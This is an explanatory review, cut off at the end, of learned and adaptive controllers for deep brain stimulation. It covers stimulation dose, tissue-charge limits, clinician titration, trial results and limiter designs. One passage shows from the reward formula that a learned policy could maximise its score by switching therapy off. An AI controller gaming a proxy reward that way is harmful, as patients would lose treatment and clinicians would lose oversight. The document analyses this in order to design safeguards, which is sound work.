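# Operating limits and clinical review triggers for reinforcement-learning controllers in implanted stimulators

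## Implanted stimulators and learned controllers

An implanted stimulator is a battery-powered device that sends short electrical pulses into nerve tissue through surgically placed electrodes. Doctors use stimulators to treat epilepsy, chronic pain and, through deep brain stimulation, the slowness, stiffness and tremor of Parkinson's disease. For most of the history of deep brain stimulation, a clinician chose the settings and the device repeated them day and night until the next appointment. Newer devices measure brain activity and adjust the pulses automatically, following a rule that engineers wrote and a clinician tuned. In a few research settings, a policy that a computer learned from data has replaced that rule. The policy turns recent measurements into the next stimulation setting.

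A learned policy may change the electrical dose every few seconds without a person approving each change. Whether that is acceptable depends on the range of settings a clinician has approved, how reliably the device stays within it, and what triggers a clinician's review when conditions change. Most of the human evidence comes from Parkinson's disease and from devices with simple programmed rules. The evidence on learned policies comes mainly from computer models.

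### The device and its dose

The pulse generator usually sits under the skin of the chest. Insulated wires carry its current to leads in the brain, each with several metal contacts near the tip. In Parkinson's disease, the usual targets are the subthalamic nucleus and the internal globus pallidus. Both are small structures in the basal ganglia, deep brain regions that help control movement. The US Food and Drug Administration's *Summary of Safety and Effectiveness Data* (2025) for Medtronic's system also describes two programmers outside the body. The clinician sets the therapy with one, and the patient can use the other to adjust it within the clinician's limits.

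*Principles of Physiologic Closed-Loop Controllers in Neuromodulation* (Marks, van Rheede and colleagues, 2026) defines the stimulation dose by its amplitude, its waveform and timing, and its location. A clinician normally fixes the location by choosing the electrode contacts. A controller is more likely to change the amplitude, pulse width or frequency.

Amplitude is the peak intensity of a pulse. A voltage-controlled stimulator holds the voltage constant, and a current-controlled stimulator holds the current constant. The two behave differently because the combined resistance of the tissue and electrode, called the impedance, drifts over time, for instance as tissue heals around a new lead. By Ohm's law, 3 volts across 1,000 ohms drive a current of 3 milliamperes. If the impedance rises to 1,500 ohms, the same 3 volts drive only 2 milliamperes, so the patient receives a third less current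 even though the settings haven't changed. A current-controlled device avoids this by measuring its own output and raising the voltage to compensate. Marks and colleagues call this internal correction a minor loop because it steadies the dose without measuring anything about the disease.

Pulse width is the duration of each pulse, commonly tens of microseconds. Multiplying it by the current gives the charge per pulse, so a current of 3 milliamperes for 60 microseconds delivers 0.18 microcoulombs. Pulse width also affects which nerve fibres respond, because fibres of different diameters need pulses of different lengths.

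Frequency is the number of pulses per second, often around 130 in deep brain stimulation. Raising it delivers more pulses without changing each one, which uses more battery and can alter the effect on the tissue. Because charge per second is the product of amplitude, pulse width and frequency, modest increases in all three can produce a large increase in dose.

A larger dose of stimulation is not always better. Stimulation does nothing useful below the level at which neurons respond, and at high levels it can spread to neighbouring regions and impair speech or cause involuntary movements. Marks and colleagues note that the relation between dose and response may even reverse.

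### Brain signals and adaptive stimulation

The contacts that deliver pulses can also record the local field potential, a small fluctuating voltage that sums the activity of the many neurons around the electrode. Software splits this signal into frequency bands and measures the strength of each. In Parkinson's disease the band of most interest is beta, at roughly 13 to 35 hertz, although definitions vary. Marks and colleagues put its upper edge at about 30 hertz, and Medtronic's adaptive feature can sense anywhere from 8 to 30 hertz. High beta power tends to accompany slowness of movement, and effective stimulation tends to lower beta power.

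Beta power is a useful but imperfect sign of symptoms. The signal is tiny (the lowest threshold a clinician can set on Medtronic's device is 0.55 microvolts), the heartbeat produces interference in the same band, and brain rhythms during sleep can overlap with it. Involuntary movements from overstimulation show up more in the faster gamma band, but gamma activity can lock on to half the stimulation frequency, so 130 pulses a second can produce a rhythm at 65 hertz. A controller that changed the stimulation frequency would therefore shift part of the signal it might be reading.

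Continuous stimulation uses fixed settings and does not use these recordings. Its weakness is that a clinician chooses the settings on one day, in one state of medication, although the patient's symptoms change by the hour. In *Developing adaptive deep brain stimulation to treat Parkinson's* (Hannon, 2026), Helen Bronte-Stewart, the Stanford neurologist who led the development of Medtronic's adaptive system, compares continuous stimulation to taking blood pressure medication without ever measuring the pressure.

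Adaptive stimulation adjusts its output in response to a sensed signal. In the single-threshold mode of Medtronic's device, the amplitude ramps up while the signal is above a chosen level and down while it is below. The dual-threshold mode has an upper and a lower level and holds the amplitude steady while the signal is between them. Both modes change only the amplitude. The clinician can also set how long the signal must stay past a threshold before the device responds, and how long a ramp takes, from a quarter of a second to half an hour.

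*Long-Term Personalized Adaptive Deep Brain Stimulation in Parkinson Disease* (2025) reports a substantial human trial of these rules in people who were already stable on continuous stimulation. Participants who tolerated both adaptive modes spent 30 days in each, in random order. According to Marks and colleagues, the dual-threshold mode gave 1.3 more hours a day of good symptom control than continuous stimulation. That is a meaningful gain, but the design favours people whom adaptive stimulation suits, and the trial did not randomise patients between adaptive and continuous treatment. The results also have no bearing on learned policies, because the trial did not test any.

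### One decision by a learned policy

Reinforcement learning is a family of methods in which a computer improves a policy by scoring the consequences of its outputs. *Offline Learning of Closed-Loop Deep Brain Stimulation Controllers for Parkinson Disease Treatment* (Gao, Feng and colleagues, 2023) reports a trial of one such controller, from Duke University, in four patients under research supervision.

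The *state* is the information available at the moment of decision: here the last ten beta measurements, taken two seconds apart, so that the policy has the past 20 seconds to go on. The *action* is a number *a* between 0 and 1, the fraction of the patient's usual clinician-chosen amplitude to deliver next. If the usual amplitude were 3 milliamperes, an action of 0.6 would mean 1.8. The *policy* is the function from state to action. Two seconds later a new beta value arrives and yields the *reward*, which Gao and colleagues set as follows:

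- if beta is below a chosen threshold, the reward is −0.3 × *a*;
- if beta is at or above the threshold, the reward is −1 − 0.3 × *a*.

With an action of 0.6, success therefore scores −0.18 and failure −1.18. Full amplitude scores −0.30 when it succeeds, so the smallest dose that keeps beta down earns the highest reward for a single step. Training, however, aims to find the policy with the highest expected *return*, which is the sum of all later rewards, with distant ones weighted less. A policy can therefore learn to deliver more current now if that tends to keep beta low for the next minute.

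Other designs let the controller adjust more settings. *Integrating neural decoding, memristive materials, and adaptive control frameworks*, a 2026 review, lists frequency and pulse width among the actions researchers have given such controllers, with rewards that weigh symptom relief against energy use. Gao and colleagues point out that threshold rules need laborious tuning for each patient, and that exercise or medication on the day of tuning may bias the result. A policy trained on data from many conditions might work in more of them.

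### Why a learned policy needs limits more than a fixed rule does

A threshold rule can also fail. If interference from the heart keeps the measured beta above the threshold, the single-threshold rule raises the amplitude to its upper limit and holds it there. This may overstimulate the patient, but a clinician can predict the failure by reading the rule.

Nobody can read a neural network that way. The full-sized Duke policy has two layers of 400 and 300 nodes and performs at least 120,000 multiplications for each decision. Training shapes its output for sequences of beta values like those in the training data. A failing lead or a new drug could produce a sequence unlike any of these. The network would still output a number between 0 and 1, and little in the design indicates whether that number is sensible. Testing can sample such cases but cannot cover every possible sequence of ten measurements.

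Learned controllers vary in how opaque they are. *Bandit Algorithms for Deep Brain Stimulation* (Gupta, Carter and colleagues, 2026) describes one that learns by tracking how well each of a limited set of frequency and amplitude settings performs. Its designers present it as transparent enough for a clinician to guide, but they have tested it only in a computational model of the brain.

Transparency would not fix the other problem, the reward. Beta power and energy use are only proxies for the patient's health, so a policy can score well on them while the patient does badly. Under the Duke reward, if beta stays above the threshold whatever the dose, because of interference or disease progression, full stimulation scores −1.3 at every step and no stimulation scores −1, so the highest-scoring policy switches the therapy off. If a patient has a disabling tremor but low beta, no stimulation scores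 0, the best possible score. Both cases are inferred from the reward formula, and Gao and colleagues do not report that either occurred.

The researchers knew that beta activity tracks the disease only in some patients. They also measured hand movement, tremor and the patient's own rating, but only once per session, which was too seldom for a reward computed every two seconds. They therefore left these measures out of the training reward and used them to judge policies instead. This is reasonable in a clinic with staff in the room. When a patient takes the device home, something else has to stop a policy from choosing a harmful setting that its reward favours, and the obvious candidate is a limit that does not depend on the reward. The example also shows that the lower limit matters as much as the upper one, because an upper limit alone would not protect a patient whose stimulation had faded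 to zero.

### The nested limits and the person who sets them

The widest limit is the device range, the settings that the hardware can produce. In Medtronic's adaptive feature, for instance, the programmer accepts amplitude limits from 0 to 25.5 milliamperes. Marks and colleagues caution that a setting may be inadvisable to try even if the device offers it.

The tissue-safety limit falls within the range of settings the device can deliver. Engineers usually express this limit as charge density, the charge in one phase of a pulse divided by the electrode's surface area, because too much charge through too small a surface can damage tissue. The limit depends on the combination of settings, so doubling the pulse width halves the highest permissible amplitude, and a smaller electrode lowers it further. Separate limits on amplitude and pulse width can therefore allow an unsafe combination even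 if each seems safe on its own.

The clinician range is narrower still and is set for each patient. After the operation, the clinician raises the stimulation step by step and notes the dose at which symptoms ease and the dose at which side effects begin. The tissue limit cannot replace this examination, because a setting far below any risk of tissue damage may still slur a patient's speech. According to the FDA's summary for Medtronic's device, the clinician must enter a lower and an upper amplitude, both at levels safe for that patient.

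The policy makes its own choices inside the clinician range. In the Duke design, the policy chooses a fraction of the clinician's amplitude, so it can never exceed that amplitude, but it can reduce stimulation to zero. A controller that changes several settings, or changes them quickly, needs an operating envelope rather than just two amplitude limits. The envelope is the full set of settings, and of changes between settings, that the controller may use in one patient without new approval. A limiter, a simple component separate from the policy, can check each request against that envelope.

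With continuous stimulation, every change goes through a person, whom Marks and colleagues call the "human in the loop". With an automatic controller, the clinician becomes a "human on the loop", who sets the target, the limits and the basic rules, then watches logs and alerts and steps in when necessary. The patient also keeps some control, such as pausing the adaptation, which on Medtronic's device returns the stimulation to a fixed setting. Marks and colleagues hold that automation may reduce how often clinicians intervene but not their responsibility. They also stress that the clinician needs an accurate mental model of the system, and they suggest the home thermostat as a model for a threshold controller. No model that simple fits a neural network, so neural networks are harder to supervise, even though supervising them matters more.

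Some developers would like less supervision. *In-Vivo Training for Deep Brain Stimulation* (2025) describes a policy trained on a "brain-on-chip" model of the basal ganglia and suggests that training could continue in live patients without further tuning by a neurologist. The policy running a month later would then differ from the one the clinician approved, and only the operating limits would remain as approved.

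### Where things stand in late 2026

The adaptive brain stimulators on the market follow programmed rules. In 2013 the FDA approved NeuroPace's closed-loop device for epilepsy, which detects signs of a seizure and responds with bursts of pulses. Medtronic has sold its adaptive feature for Parkinson's disease in Japan since 2020. Medtronic (2025) announced European and British approval in January 2025, and the FDA approved the feature on 20 February. Patients already had implants with the feature disabled, so software could switch it on without surgery. According to the newsletter *Neurotech has a timing problem* (BCI, Decoded, 2026), an October 2026 update to the FDA's record of the feature is not a new approval.

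In 2021, the Italian company Newronika announced its first CE mark, the certification needed for sale in Europe, while its device's adaptive function was still under clinical evaluation (Newronika, 2021). It announced a mark for the adaptive system in March 2025 (Newronika, 2025) and another in July 2026 for a release that adds a cloud platform for neural data (Newronika, 2026). The announcement describes stimulation that follows adaptive settings specific to each patient, not a reinforcement-learning policy, although the company says that its technology "learns from brain signals". The device remains investigational in the United States.

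Learned policies are much further from routine use. *Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning Controller for Deep Brain Stimulation in Parkinson's Disease* (2025) concludes that its findings support the clinical viability of such controllers, but the findings come from a simulation of the disease, which cannot show how patients would fare.

The newest human work on adaptive stimulation concerns walking. *Brain Stimulation That Adapts to Parkinson’s Patients’ Every Step* (Krigel, 2026) reports that an implant at the University of California, San Francisco, detected neural signals of each step and adjusted stimulation within fractions of a second. *Activity-dependent adaptive deep brain stimulation improves gait in Parkinson’s disease* (Scafa, de Seta and colleagues, 2026), from a Lausanne group, was published on the same day. Both studies involve recognising a step or an activity, and neither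 appears to have attempted the different task of learning from reward which dose to give. The Duke trial still seems to be the most recent published use of a reinforcement-learning policy for deep brain stimulation in patients, though a smaller or unpublished trial could easily have been missed.

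## Setting the approved range

A clinician sets the approved range by starting with every setting the hardware can deliver and removing those that don't suit the patient. The Percept PC, the stimulator in Medtronic's main adaptive trial, can deliver 0 to 25.5 milliamperes (mA) in pulses of 20 to 450 microseconds (µs) at 2 to 250 hertz (Hz), although its software blocks some combinations. A patient with Parkinson's disease may need only about 3 mA, 60 µs and 130 Hz.

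The tissue limit, which is based mostly on animal evidence, rules out some of these settings. Examining the patient rules out many more. The evidence for this second step comes from human trials of rule-based adaptive devices, none of which tested a learned policy.

### The tissue limit

The usual limit on charge density in deep brain stimulation is 30 microcoulombs (µC) per square centimetre in each phase of a pulse. A standard contact has a surface area of 0.06 cm², so the limit allows 30 × 0.06 = 1.8 µC per phase. With a pulse width of 60 µs, this allows a current of 30 mA, which is more than the Percept PC can deliver, but with a pulse width of 450 µs it allows only 4 mA.

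At this device's maximum amplitude of 25.5 mA, a pulse about 71 µs wide delivers 1.8 µC and reaches the charge-density limit of 30 µC/cm². Combining that amplitude with the widest pulse, if the software allowed it, would produce 191 µC/cm², more than six times the limit. For the much smaller 0.01 cm² contacts in *Hypothalamic Deep Brain Stimulation Reduces Weight Gain in an Obesity-Animal Model*, the same limit allows 0.3 µC, or 5 mA at 60 µs.

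The tissue limit on charge density excluded only about half of the settings on two older Medtronic stimulators. Kuncel and Grill (2004), in *Selection of stimulus parameters for deep brain stimulation*, counted 91 voltages, 10 pulse widths and 28 frequencies on these models. Of the 25,480 possible combinations, 12,964 fell within the limit.

Manufacturers don't necessarily enforce the tissue limit. Abbott, which makes deep brain stimulators, states that its programmer displays a warning when the settings exceed 30 µC/cm². A warning can work when a clinician is choosing the settings, but not when a policy changes them with no clinician present. An automatic controller's operating envelope therefore has to include the tissue limit.

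### Shannon's formula and its weaknesses

Researchers often estimate where tissue damage begins with a formula that Shannon published in 1992:

log D = k − log Q

Here D is the charge density in µC/cm², Q is the charge per phase in µC, and the logarithms are to base 10. The constant k marks the boundary between safe and damaging stimulation, and researchers usually set it between 1.5 and 2.0. Because the formula includes charge per phase as well as density, a large contact has a lower density limit than a small one.

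For a contact of area A, D equals Q/A, so the formula becomes Q² = A × 10ᵏ. A standard contact has an area of 0.06 cm², which gives a Q of about 2.1 µC with the common choice of k = 1.85, or about 1.4 µC with k = 1.5. The table converts these charges into the highest permitted current.

| Pulse width | Limit of 30 µC/cm² | Shannon, k = 1.85 | Shannon, k = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 µs | 30.0 mA | 34.3 mA | 23.0 mA |
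| 90 µs | 20.0 mA | 22.9 mA | 15.3 mA |
| 210 µs | 8.6 mA | 9.8 mA | 6.6 mA |
| 450 µs | 4.0 mA | 4.6 mA | 3.1 mA |

For this contact, 30 µC/cm² corresponds to a k of about 1.73, so this limit is a little stricter than the common version of the formula and looser than the strictest one.

The formula rests on narrow evidence from experiments on the cortex of cats, in which the electrodes lay outside the brain's outer membrane. A deep brain stimulation lead, by contrast, sits inside the tissue for years. Shannon offered the formula as a framework for designing future animal studies and wrote that a fuller model would include pulse rate, pulse duration and length of exposure. The omission of pulse rate matters for any controller that changes frequency, because going from 130 to 250 hertz nearly doubles the charge per second without changing D or Q.

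*A universal model of electrochemical safety limits in vivo for electrophysiological stimulation* adds electrode shape and contact material to the list of omissions. *Electrochemical and electrophysiological considerations for clinical high channel count neural interfaces* also notes that the safe current does not fall in simple proportion as pulses lengthen, so the columns above simplify the actual relationship.

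Li, Frederick and colleagues (2024), in *NeurostimML*, tested the formula on 385 sets of stimulation settings from 58 studies. About half of the settings had damaged tissue, so guessing would have classified about 50% correctly. The formula classified at most 64% correctly, and it labelled 63 to 66% of the damaging settings as safe. Adding the 30 µC/cm² limit for large contacts and a separate charge limit for very small ones hardly improved accuracy.

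These figures are worrying, but they do not apply directly to deep brain stimulation because the database mixes nerves with brain tissue and tiny electrodes with large ones. Li and colleagues also trained a machine-learning model with 13 inputs, including the charge delivered per day, and it reached 88% accuracy. Its accuracy on a new experiment may be lower because they split individual settings at random between training and testing, so settings from the same experiment could appear in both.

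The formula can also be too strict. *Non-clinical and Pre-clinical Testing to Demonstrate Safety of the Barostim Neo Electrode* reports no stimulation damage from coated electrodes at up to 255 µC/cm² in living tissue, although the formula put the threshold for an uncoated electrode of that size near 90 µC/cm². *Electrical Stimulation Mapping of Brain Function* describes three patients whose brain tissue, examined a day after stimulation at 52 to 57 µC/cm², showed no damage attributable to the current. That stimulation was brief, however, so the finding is weak evidence of safety for a device that runs for years.

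Researchers disagree about whether 30 µC/cm² is a cautious limit. *Hypothalamic Deep Brain Stimulation Reduces Weight Gain in an Obesity-Animal Model* describes it as conservative. Kuncel and Grill modelled how current density varies across a contact and called the limit "a liberal estimate". Their view seems better supported, since an average over the whole surface can understate the density at spots where the current concentrates.

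Ordinary treatment stays well below the limit. Kuncel and Grill cite average settings of 3 volts and 82 µs for stimulation of the subthalamic nucleus. Even on their pessimistic assumption of 500 ohms impedance, those settings use about 27% of the permitted charge. Most patients would have side effects long before stimulation approached the limit.

### Finding the patient's own limits

Titration is the step-by-step search for the lowest amplitude that controls the symptoms acceptably and the highest that the patient tolerates. *Unraveling the complexities of programming neural adaptive deep brain stimulation* (Wilkins, Melbourne and colleagues, 2023) is a guide based on Stanford's experience with three research devices. It lists involuntary movements, pulling of the face, unclear speech and tingling as the side effects that set the upper limit.

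The Stanford group suggests testing the amplitudes in random order while a motion sensor measures a simple task such as bending the wrist. Random order makes it harder to mistake tiredness or the patient's expectation of improvement for an effect of the current. The same session can show whether beta power falls as the amplitude rises. A controller that relies on beta power needs that relation to hold between the two limits, where it will operate.

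Holding each step for a few minutes tests some symptoms better than others. Kuncel and Grill report that tremor usually responds to stimulation at once and rigidity within a minute, but slowness of movement can take hours or days to improve fully. When stimulation stops, tremor returns within minutes, while slowness may take up to an hour to return. If the clinician lowers the dose in quick steps, the patient may still be moving well because of the previous, higher dose, and the clinician may approve a minimum that is too low.

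Medication complicates the test further. Stanslaski, Summers and colleagues (2024), in *Sensing data and methodology from the Adaptive DBS Algorithm for Personalized Therapy*, describe how clinicians handled this in ADAPT-PD, Medtronic's main adaptive trial:

1. With the patient off medication, they found the highest safe amplitude that controlled symptoms with minimal side effects. This became the upper limit.
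2. With the patient on medication, they found the lowest amplitude that still controlled symptoms. This became the lower limit.
3. With the patient off medication again, they recorded beta power at set amplitudes and used the readings to choose the thresholds at which the device would react.
4. After the medication had taken effect, they checked the whole arrangement and adjusted the lower limit if symptoms broke through.

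The two medication states roughly represent the patient's greatest and smallest need for stimulation, so the range covers an ordinary day. But a stimulation amplitude that the patient tolerates without medication may cause involuntary movements when the drug is at its peak. The controller should have reduced the amplitude by then, but interference in the signal could keep it high. A learned policy's errors are harder to foresee, so it would be safer to approve an upper limit only if the patient tolerates it in both states.

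In the dual-threshold mode, if the clinician misjudges an amplitude limit, the corresponding signal threshold will also be wrong, and the device will react at the wrong level of beta power. This happens because the beta power recorded at the lower amplitude limit becomes the upper threshold, and the beta power recorded at the upper amplitude limit becomes the lower threshold.

Most patients have a lead on each side of the brain. Each side needs its own limits, but the two sets of limits must also work in combination. In ADAPT-PD's single-threshold mode, a signal from one side changed the amplitude on both, so activity on only one side could raise stimulation to the upper limit on both.

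Routine care may involve less testing than the trial did. Medtronic's *BrainSense™ and Adaptive DBS (aDBS)*, a 2026 overview for clinicians, describes a commercial procedure that uses recordings from daily life and needs no off-medication visit beyond the one for initial programming. This is easier for patients, who find off-medication visits unpleasant, but the trial's results came from a more demanding procedure than many later patients will have.

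### Why separate ranges are not enough

A hypothetical patient's usual settings are 3.0 mA, 60 µs and 130 Hz. After titration, the clinician approves amplitudes from 2.0 to 3.5 mA at that pulse width and frequency. At the upper limit, each pulse delivers 0.21 µC, which gives a charge density of 3.5 µC/cm² on a standard contact, less than an eighth of the tissue limit.

Suppose the clinician also lets the controller choose pulse widths from 60 to 90 µs, because other patients do well on them. At 3.5 mA and 90 µs, each pulse delivers 0.315 µC, which is 50% more charge than any pulse the patient received in testing, even though both ranges look modest. If the frequency can also rise to 180 hertz, the charge per second more than doubles, from 27 to 57 µC. The charge density is still only 5.25 µC/cm², which would not trigger a tissue warning.

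One remedy is to limit the product of amplitude and pulse width to the tested maximum of 0.21 µC. At 90 µs the controller could then deliver at most 2.3 mA. This limit works reasonably well for longer pulses but fails for shorter ones. It would allow 7 mA at 30 µs, and a given charge excites nerve fibres more readily when delivered in a shorter pulse. The separate upper limit of 3.5 mA therefore has to stay in force.

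Even together, the two limits don't show how the patient would respond to a new combination. Kuncel and Grill note that shorter pulses widen the gap between the dose that helps and the dose that causes side effects, so the patient's comfortable range is probably narrower at 90 µs than at 60 µs. Only an examination can show where that range lies. Frequency also has limits unrelated to charge. Abbott advises against programming below 30 hertz because the stimulation may drive a tremor at the same frequency.

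Testing every combination of amplitude, pulse width and frequency is not practical. The example patient has 16 approved amplitudes in steps of 0.1 mA. With four pulse widths and six frequencies, there would be 384 combinations, which would take 32 hours to test at five minutes each. A sensible compromise is to let the controller change only the amplitude, or let it choose from a short list of combinations that the clinician has tested. In all the human trials in this section, the controller changed only the amplitude.

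The clinician also needs to know which physical quantity the limit controls. Suppose the example patient had an older, voltage-controlled device, and the clinician approved 2.0 to 3.5 volts when the impedance was 1,000 ohms. If the impedance falls to 750 ohms, the approved voltages produce 2.7 to 4.7 mA instead of 2.0 to 3.5 mA. At 3 volts, the patient now receives 4 mA, which is more than the highest current the clinician tested, even though nobody has changed a setting.

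Setting the limit in milliamperes on a current-controlled device avoids most of this problem. On a voltage-controlled device, the clinician could choose an upper limit that is safe even at the lowest plausible impedance. For this patient, that limit would be about 2.6 volts, which keeps the current below 3.5 mA at 750 ohms but provides too little stimulation when the impedance is higher.

### What ADAPT-PD found

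ADAPT-PD enrolled 68 people, of whom 57 had a brain signal that met the trial's requirements. Interference spoiled the recording in six of the other 11. Clinicians successfully set up adaptive stimulation in 45 of the 52 people who reached that stage.

Clinicians had up to two months to adjust the amplitude limits, the thresholds and the speed of change. During this period, according to Medtronic, about 23% of patients had worsening Parkinson's symptoms and about 25% had involuntary movements. Too low or too high a dose would cause these problems, but a badly chosen threshold could be the reason just as easily as a badly chosen amplitude limit. Reprogramming resolved every stimulation-related event except one case of insomnia. Even specialist centres using a detailed procedure evidently did not always find suitable settings at the first attempt, so a newly approved range is best treated as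 provisional.

In the month-long evaluation that followed, five of 40 participants had side effects from stimulation in the dual-threshold mode and eight of 35 in the single-threshold mode. None of the side effects were serious. *Long-Term Personalized Adaptive Deep Brain Stimulation in Parkinson Disease* reports that 91% of participants in the dual-threshold mode and 79% in the single-threshold mode met the trial's main goal. Participants met this undemanding goal if they lost less than two hours a day of good symptom control compared with continuous stimulation. The researchers chose the two-hour margin after the trial had begun.

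Forty-four of the 45 participants chose to stay on adaptive stimulation. This is encouraging, but they knew when they were receiving it, and the trial had already lost a third of its enrollees. The trial supports the claim that clinicians can set a workable amplitude range for a rule-based controller in selected patients. It did not compare ways of choosing the range.

### Why the lower limit is no longer zero

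In most early studies of adaptive stimulation, the amplitude could fall to zero because the aim was to stimulate only when beta power was high. One early design aimed to have the current on about half the time. Stanslaski and colleagues cite energy savings of roughly 48 to 74% in short studies, and *Adaptive Deep Brain Stimulation for Parkinson's Disease*, a 2026 review, cites an average of about 55% across 19 small studies.

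However, Wilkins and colleagues report that symptoms sometimes came back, especially tremor. The likely reason they give is that tremor itself can lower beta power. A controller that treats low beta as a sign of good health may then reduce the current just as the patient begins to shake, which can make the tremor worse and keep beta low. Voluntary movement also lowers beta, so a patient could lose stimulation by being active.

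A lower limit above zero breaks this cycle, provided it is high enough to control the tremor. ADAPT-PD therefore used a lower limit that still gave each patient acceptable relief. Medtronic reported much smaller energy savings, 15% in the single-threshold mode and 13% in the dual-threshold mode. Other differences between the trials may explain part of the gap, but a device that never switches off cannot save as much energy as one that does. The smaller savings seem worth accepting because controlling symptoms matters more than saving battery power.

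The reward for a learned policy like Duke's favours no stimulation whenever beta is low. With such a policy, the example patient's lower limit of 2.0 mA would keep some treatment in place during a tremor.

### Ranges in the gait trials

Two recent trials tried adaptive stimulation for walking, which ordinary deep brain stimulation often fails to improve. They set their ranges in different ways.

*Adaptive deep brain stimulation for dynamic gait control in Parkinson's disease* (Louie, Balakid and colleagues, 2026) reports on five patients in San Francisco. The device varied the amplitude between 0.5 and 1.0 times each patient's usual setting, raising it as the opposite leg swung forward and lowering it during the rest of the step. The upper limit was a dose that each patient already received every day, which is a cautious choice and requires no new search for the highest tolerable amplitude.

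In the clinic, the patients' steps became slightly more equal in length, with a median reduction in asymmetry of 3.5%. The length and timing of their steps also varied less, but with five patients these reductions were not statistically significant. Three patients then tried the system at home for 8 to 10 days in each of three conditions, without knowing which was active. They fell less often with adaptive stimulation than with continuous stimulation, their other symptoms remained under control, and the researchers recorded no adverse events. One condition used the same range with the timing reversed, which could help a larger trial separate the benefit of good timing from that of a lower average dose.

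A fixed fraction of the usual amplitude is convenient, but it may not match the patient's titrated limits. For the example patient, half the usual amplitude is 1.5 mA, which is below the lowest dose that controlled the symptoms. In the gait trial, a patient received the lower dose for only part of each step. A slower controller might keep the patient at that dose for hours, long enough for slowness and stiffness to return. The right lower limit therefore depends partly on how long the controller is allowed to stay there.

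In *Low-Frequency Adaptive Deep Brain Stimulation for Parkinson's Disease* (2025), Negi, Cui and colleagues at Stanford set a new amplitude range for each patient at 60 hertz instead of the usual 140. They first raised the amplitude from zero to the patient's usual level and checked that the patient could tolerate it. They then searched for the highest tolerable amplitude, up to a safety cap of 125% of the usual level. Finally, patients stepped in place at different amplitudes, in random order. The lower limit was an amplitude above zero that improved gait acceptably, and the upper limit was an amplitude above the usual level that did not worsen gait. If no such upper amplitude existed, the usual level became the upper limit.

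At 60 hertz, symptoms returned immediately in two of the eight patients, although the amplitude was no higher than they were used to. A third patient passed the first test but became very uncomfortable after longer exposure. An amplitude range that is safe at one frequency may therefore be unsuitable at another, and a brief test will not always reveal the problem.

The three patients who froze while stepping without stimulation improved at 60 hertz, with either adaptive or continuous stimulation. Across the whole group, though, gait did not differ significantly between conditions. Tremor and overall motor scores were better at the patients' usual 140 hertz. *Proceedings of the 13th annual deep brain stimulation think tank* describes related work from the same laboratory, in which adaptive and continuous stimulation at 140 hertz improved gait and overall motor scores by about the same amount.

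The 60-hertz result shows a weakness of titrating for one symptom. Negi and colleagues chose limits that suited walking, but patients got too little tremor relief within them. The same could happen with a learned policy if the clinician approved its range by watching only the symptom that its reward measures. A better test would cover each of the patient's main symptoms, and the clinician would exclude any amplitude that left one of them uncontrolled.

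### A narrow range or a wide one

A narrow range limits the harm a mistake can do. If the example patient's controller may deliver only 2.8 to 3.2 mA, a false signal can move the dose by no more than 0.2 mA from its usual value. With a range of 0 to 3.5 mA, the same false signal could switch the treatment off. False signals occur in practice. *Chronic adaptive deep brain stimulation for Parkinson's disease*, a study of eight patients on commercial dual-threshold stimulation, reports programming problems that included wrong adjustments caused by interference. Six of the eight patients still chose to keep the adaptive mode.

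Some patients have little room for adjustment. *Transformer-based long-term predictor of subthalamic beta activity in Parkinson's disease* describes four patients who tried both kinds of stimulation. In one, tremor returned as the amplitude approached its minimum, so the clinicians had to keep the upper and lower limits close together. That patient eventually chose continuous stimulation because it suppressed the tremor better.

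A range can also be too narrow. An adaptive device helps only if it can change the dose enough to matter, and a patient whose needs vary widely over the day may gain nothing from a change of 0.2 mA. Wilkins and colleagues add that if beta power hardly changes between the lower and upper amplitude, the controller will be responding mainly to noise. The patient would then have the risks of automatic adjustment without its benefits, and continuous stimulation would be the better choice.

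The upper limit also affects how quickly the controller can comfortably change the current, since patients tend to notice tingling or nausea when the current rises quickly near the top of the range. A lower limit may make faster adjustment comfortable for someone with mild symptoms, but someone with severe symptoms may need the higher dose and have to accept slower changes.

None of these studies assigned patients to narrow or wide ranges, so the choice is a matter of judgement. For a learned policy, there is a stronger case for starting with a narrow range around settings the patient already uses, then widening one end at a time after testing. A range that is too narrow denies the patient some benefit until the next visit, while one that is too wide may cause a night without effective treatment or an afternoon of involuntary movements. The lower end needs a longer test because slowness at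 a low dose may take an hour to return, whereas tingling at a high dose appears within seconds. For the example patient, a first range of 2.5 to 3.2 mA would leave some of the titrated range unused, and the clinician could extend it towards 2.0 and 3.5 mA once home recordings showed that the signal still tracked the symptoms.

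## Holding the policy to the range

An approved range protects a patient only if the device cannot deliver anything outside it. Engineers can restrict the settings a policy can output, correct its output before the device delivers stimulation, or train it to avoid forbidden settings. The first two methods can rule out violations, but training can only make them unlikely.

These methods come from reinforcement-learning theory and from tests on simulated tasks, few of them medical. The Duke trial used one of these methods, scaling, with a learned policy in four patients. Other human evidence comes from stimulators that apply simple versions of the same ideas to programmed rules.

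### Scaling and clipping

Scaling converts the policy's output into a position within the approved range. If the output *a* lies between 0 and 1, and L and U are the lower and upper limits, the device delivers

A = L + a × (U − L)

The example patient's limits are 2.0 and 3.5 mA, so an output of 0.6 gives 2.9 mA. No value of *a* can produce an amplitude outside the limits. The Duke policy's output was a fraction of the usual amplitude, which is equivalent to setting L to zero.

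The guarantee holds only if *a* lies between 0 and 1. Designers usually end the network with a function that maps any number into that interval, but a software fault can produce a value that is not a number, so the device needs a rule for that case.

Scaling also makes the dose depend on the limits. If the clinician raises the upper limit from 3.5 to 4.0 mA, an output of 0.9 produces 3.8 mA instead of 3.35 mA, although neither the policy nor the patient's signal has changed. Widening the range can therefore raise the dose of a patient who was doing well.

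Clipping lets the policy request any amplitude and replaces a request outside the range with the nearest limit:

A = min(U, max(L, request))

With a range of 2.0 to 3.5 mA, a limiter reduces a request for 4.1 mA to 3.5 mA and raises a request for 1.2 mA to 2.0 mA. It needs only the request and the two stored limits, so it can work without access to the policy. Raising the upper limit changes the output only for requests above the old one.

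Clipping ignores how far a request exceeds the limit. The stimulator delivers 3.5 mA whether the controller requests 3.6 mA or 36 mA. A request for 36 mA almost certainly comes from a fault, yet the patient would still receive the highest approved dose. It would be safer to clip small excesses and stop automatic adjustment after a large one.

### Limiting the speed of change

A policy that stays within the range can still change the current uncomfortably fast. The limiter can prevent this by also capping the change from one step to the next. Suppose the example patient is receiving 3.0 mA, the permitted change is 0.1 mA per step, and the policy requests 4.1 mA. The limiter then works as follows:

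1. It clips the request to the upper limit of 3.5 mA.
2. It adds the permitted change to the present amplitude, which gives 3.1 mA.
3. Because 3.5 mA is more than 3.1 mA, the device delivers 3.1 mA.

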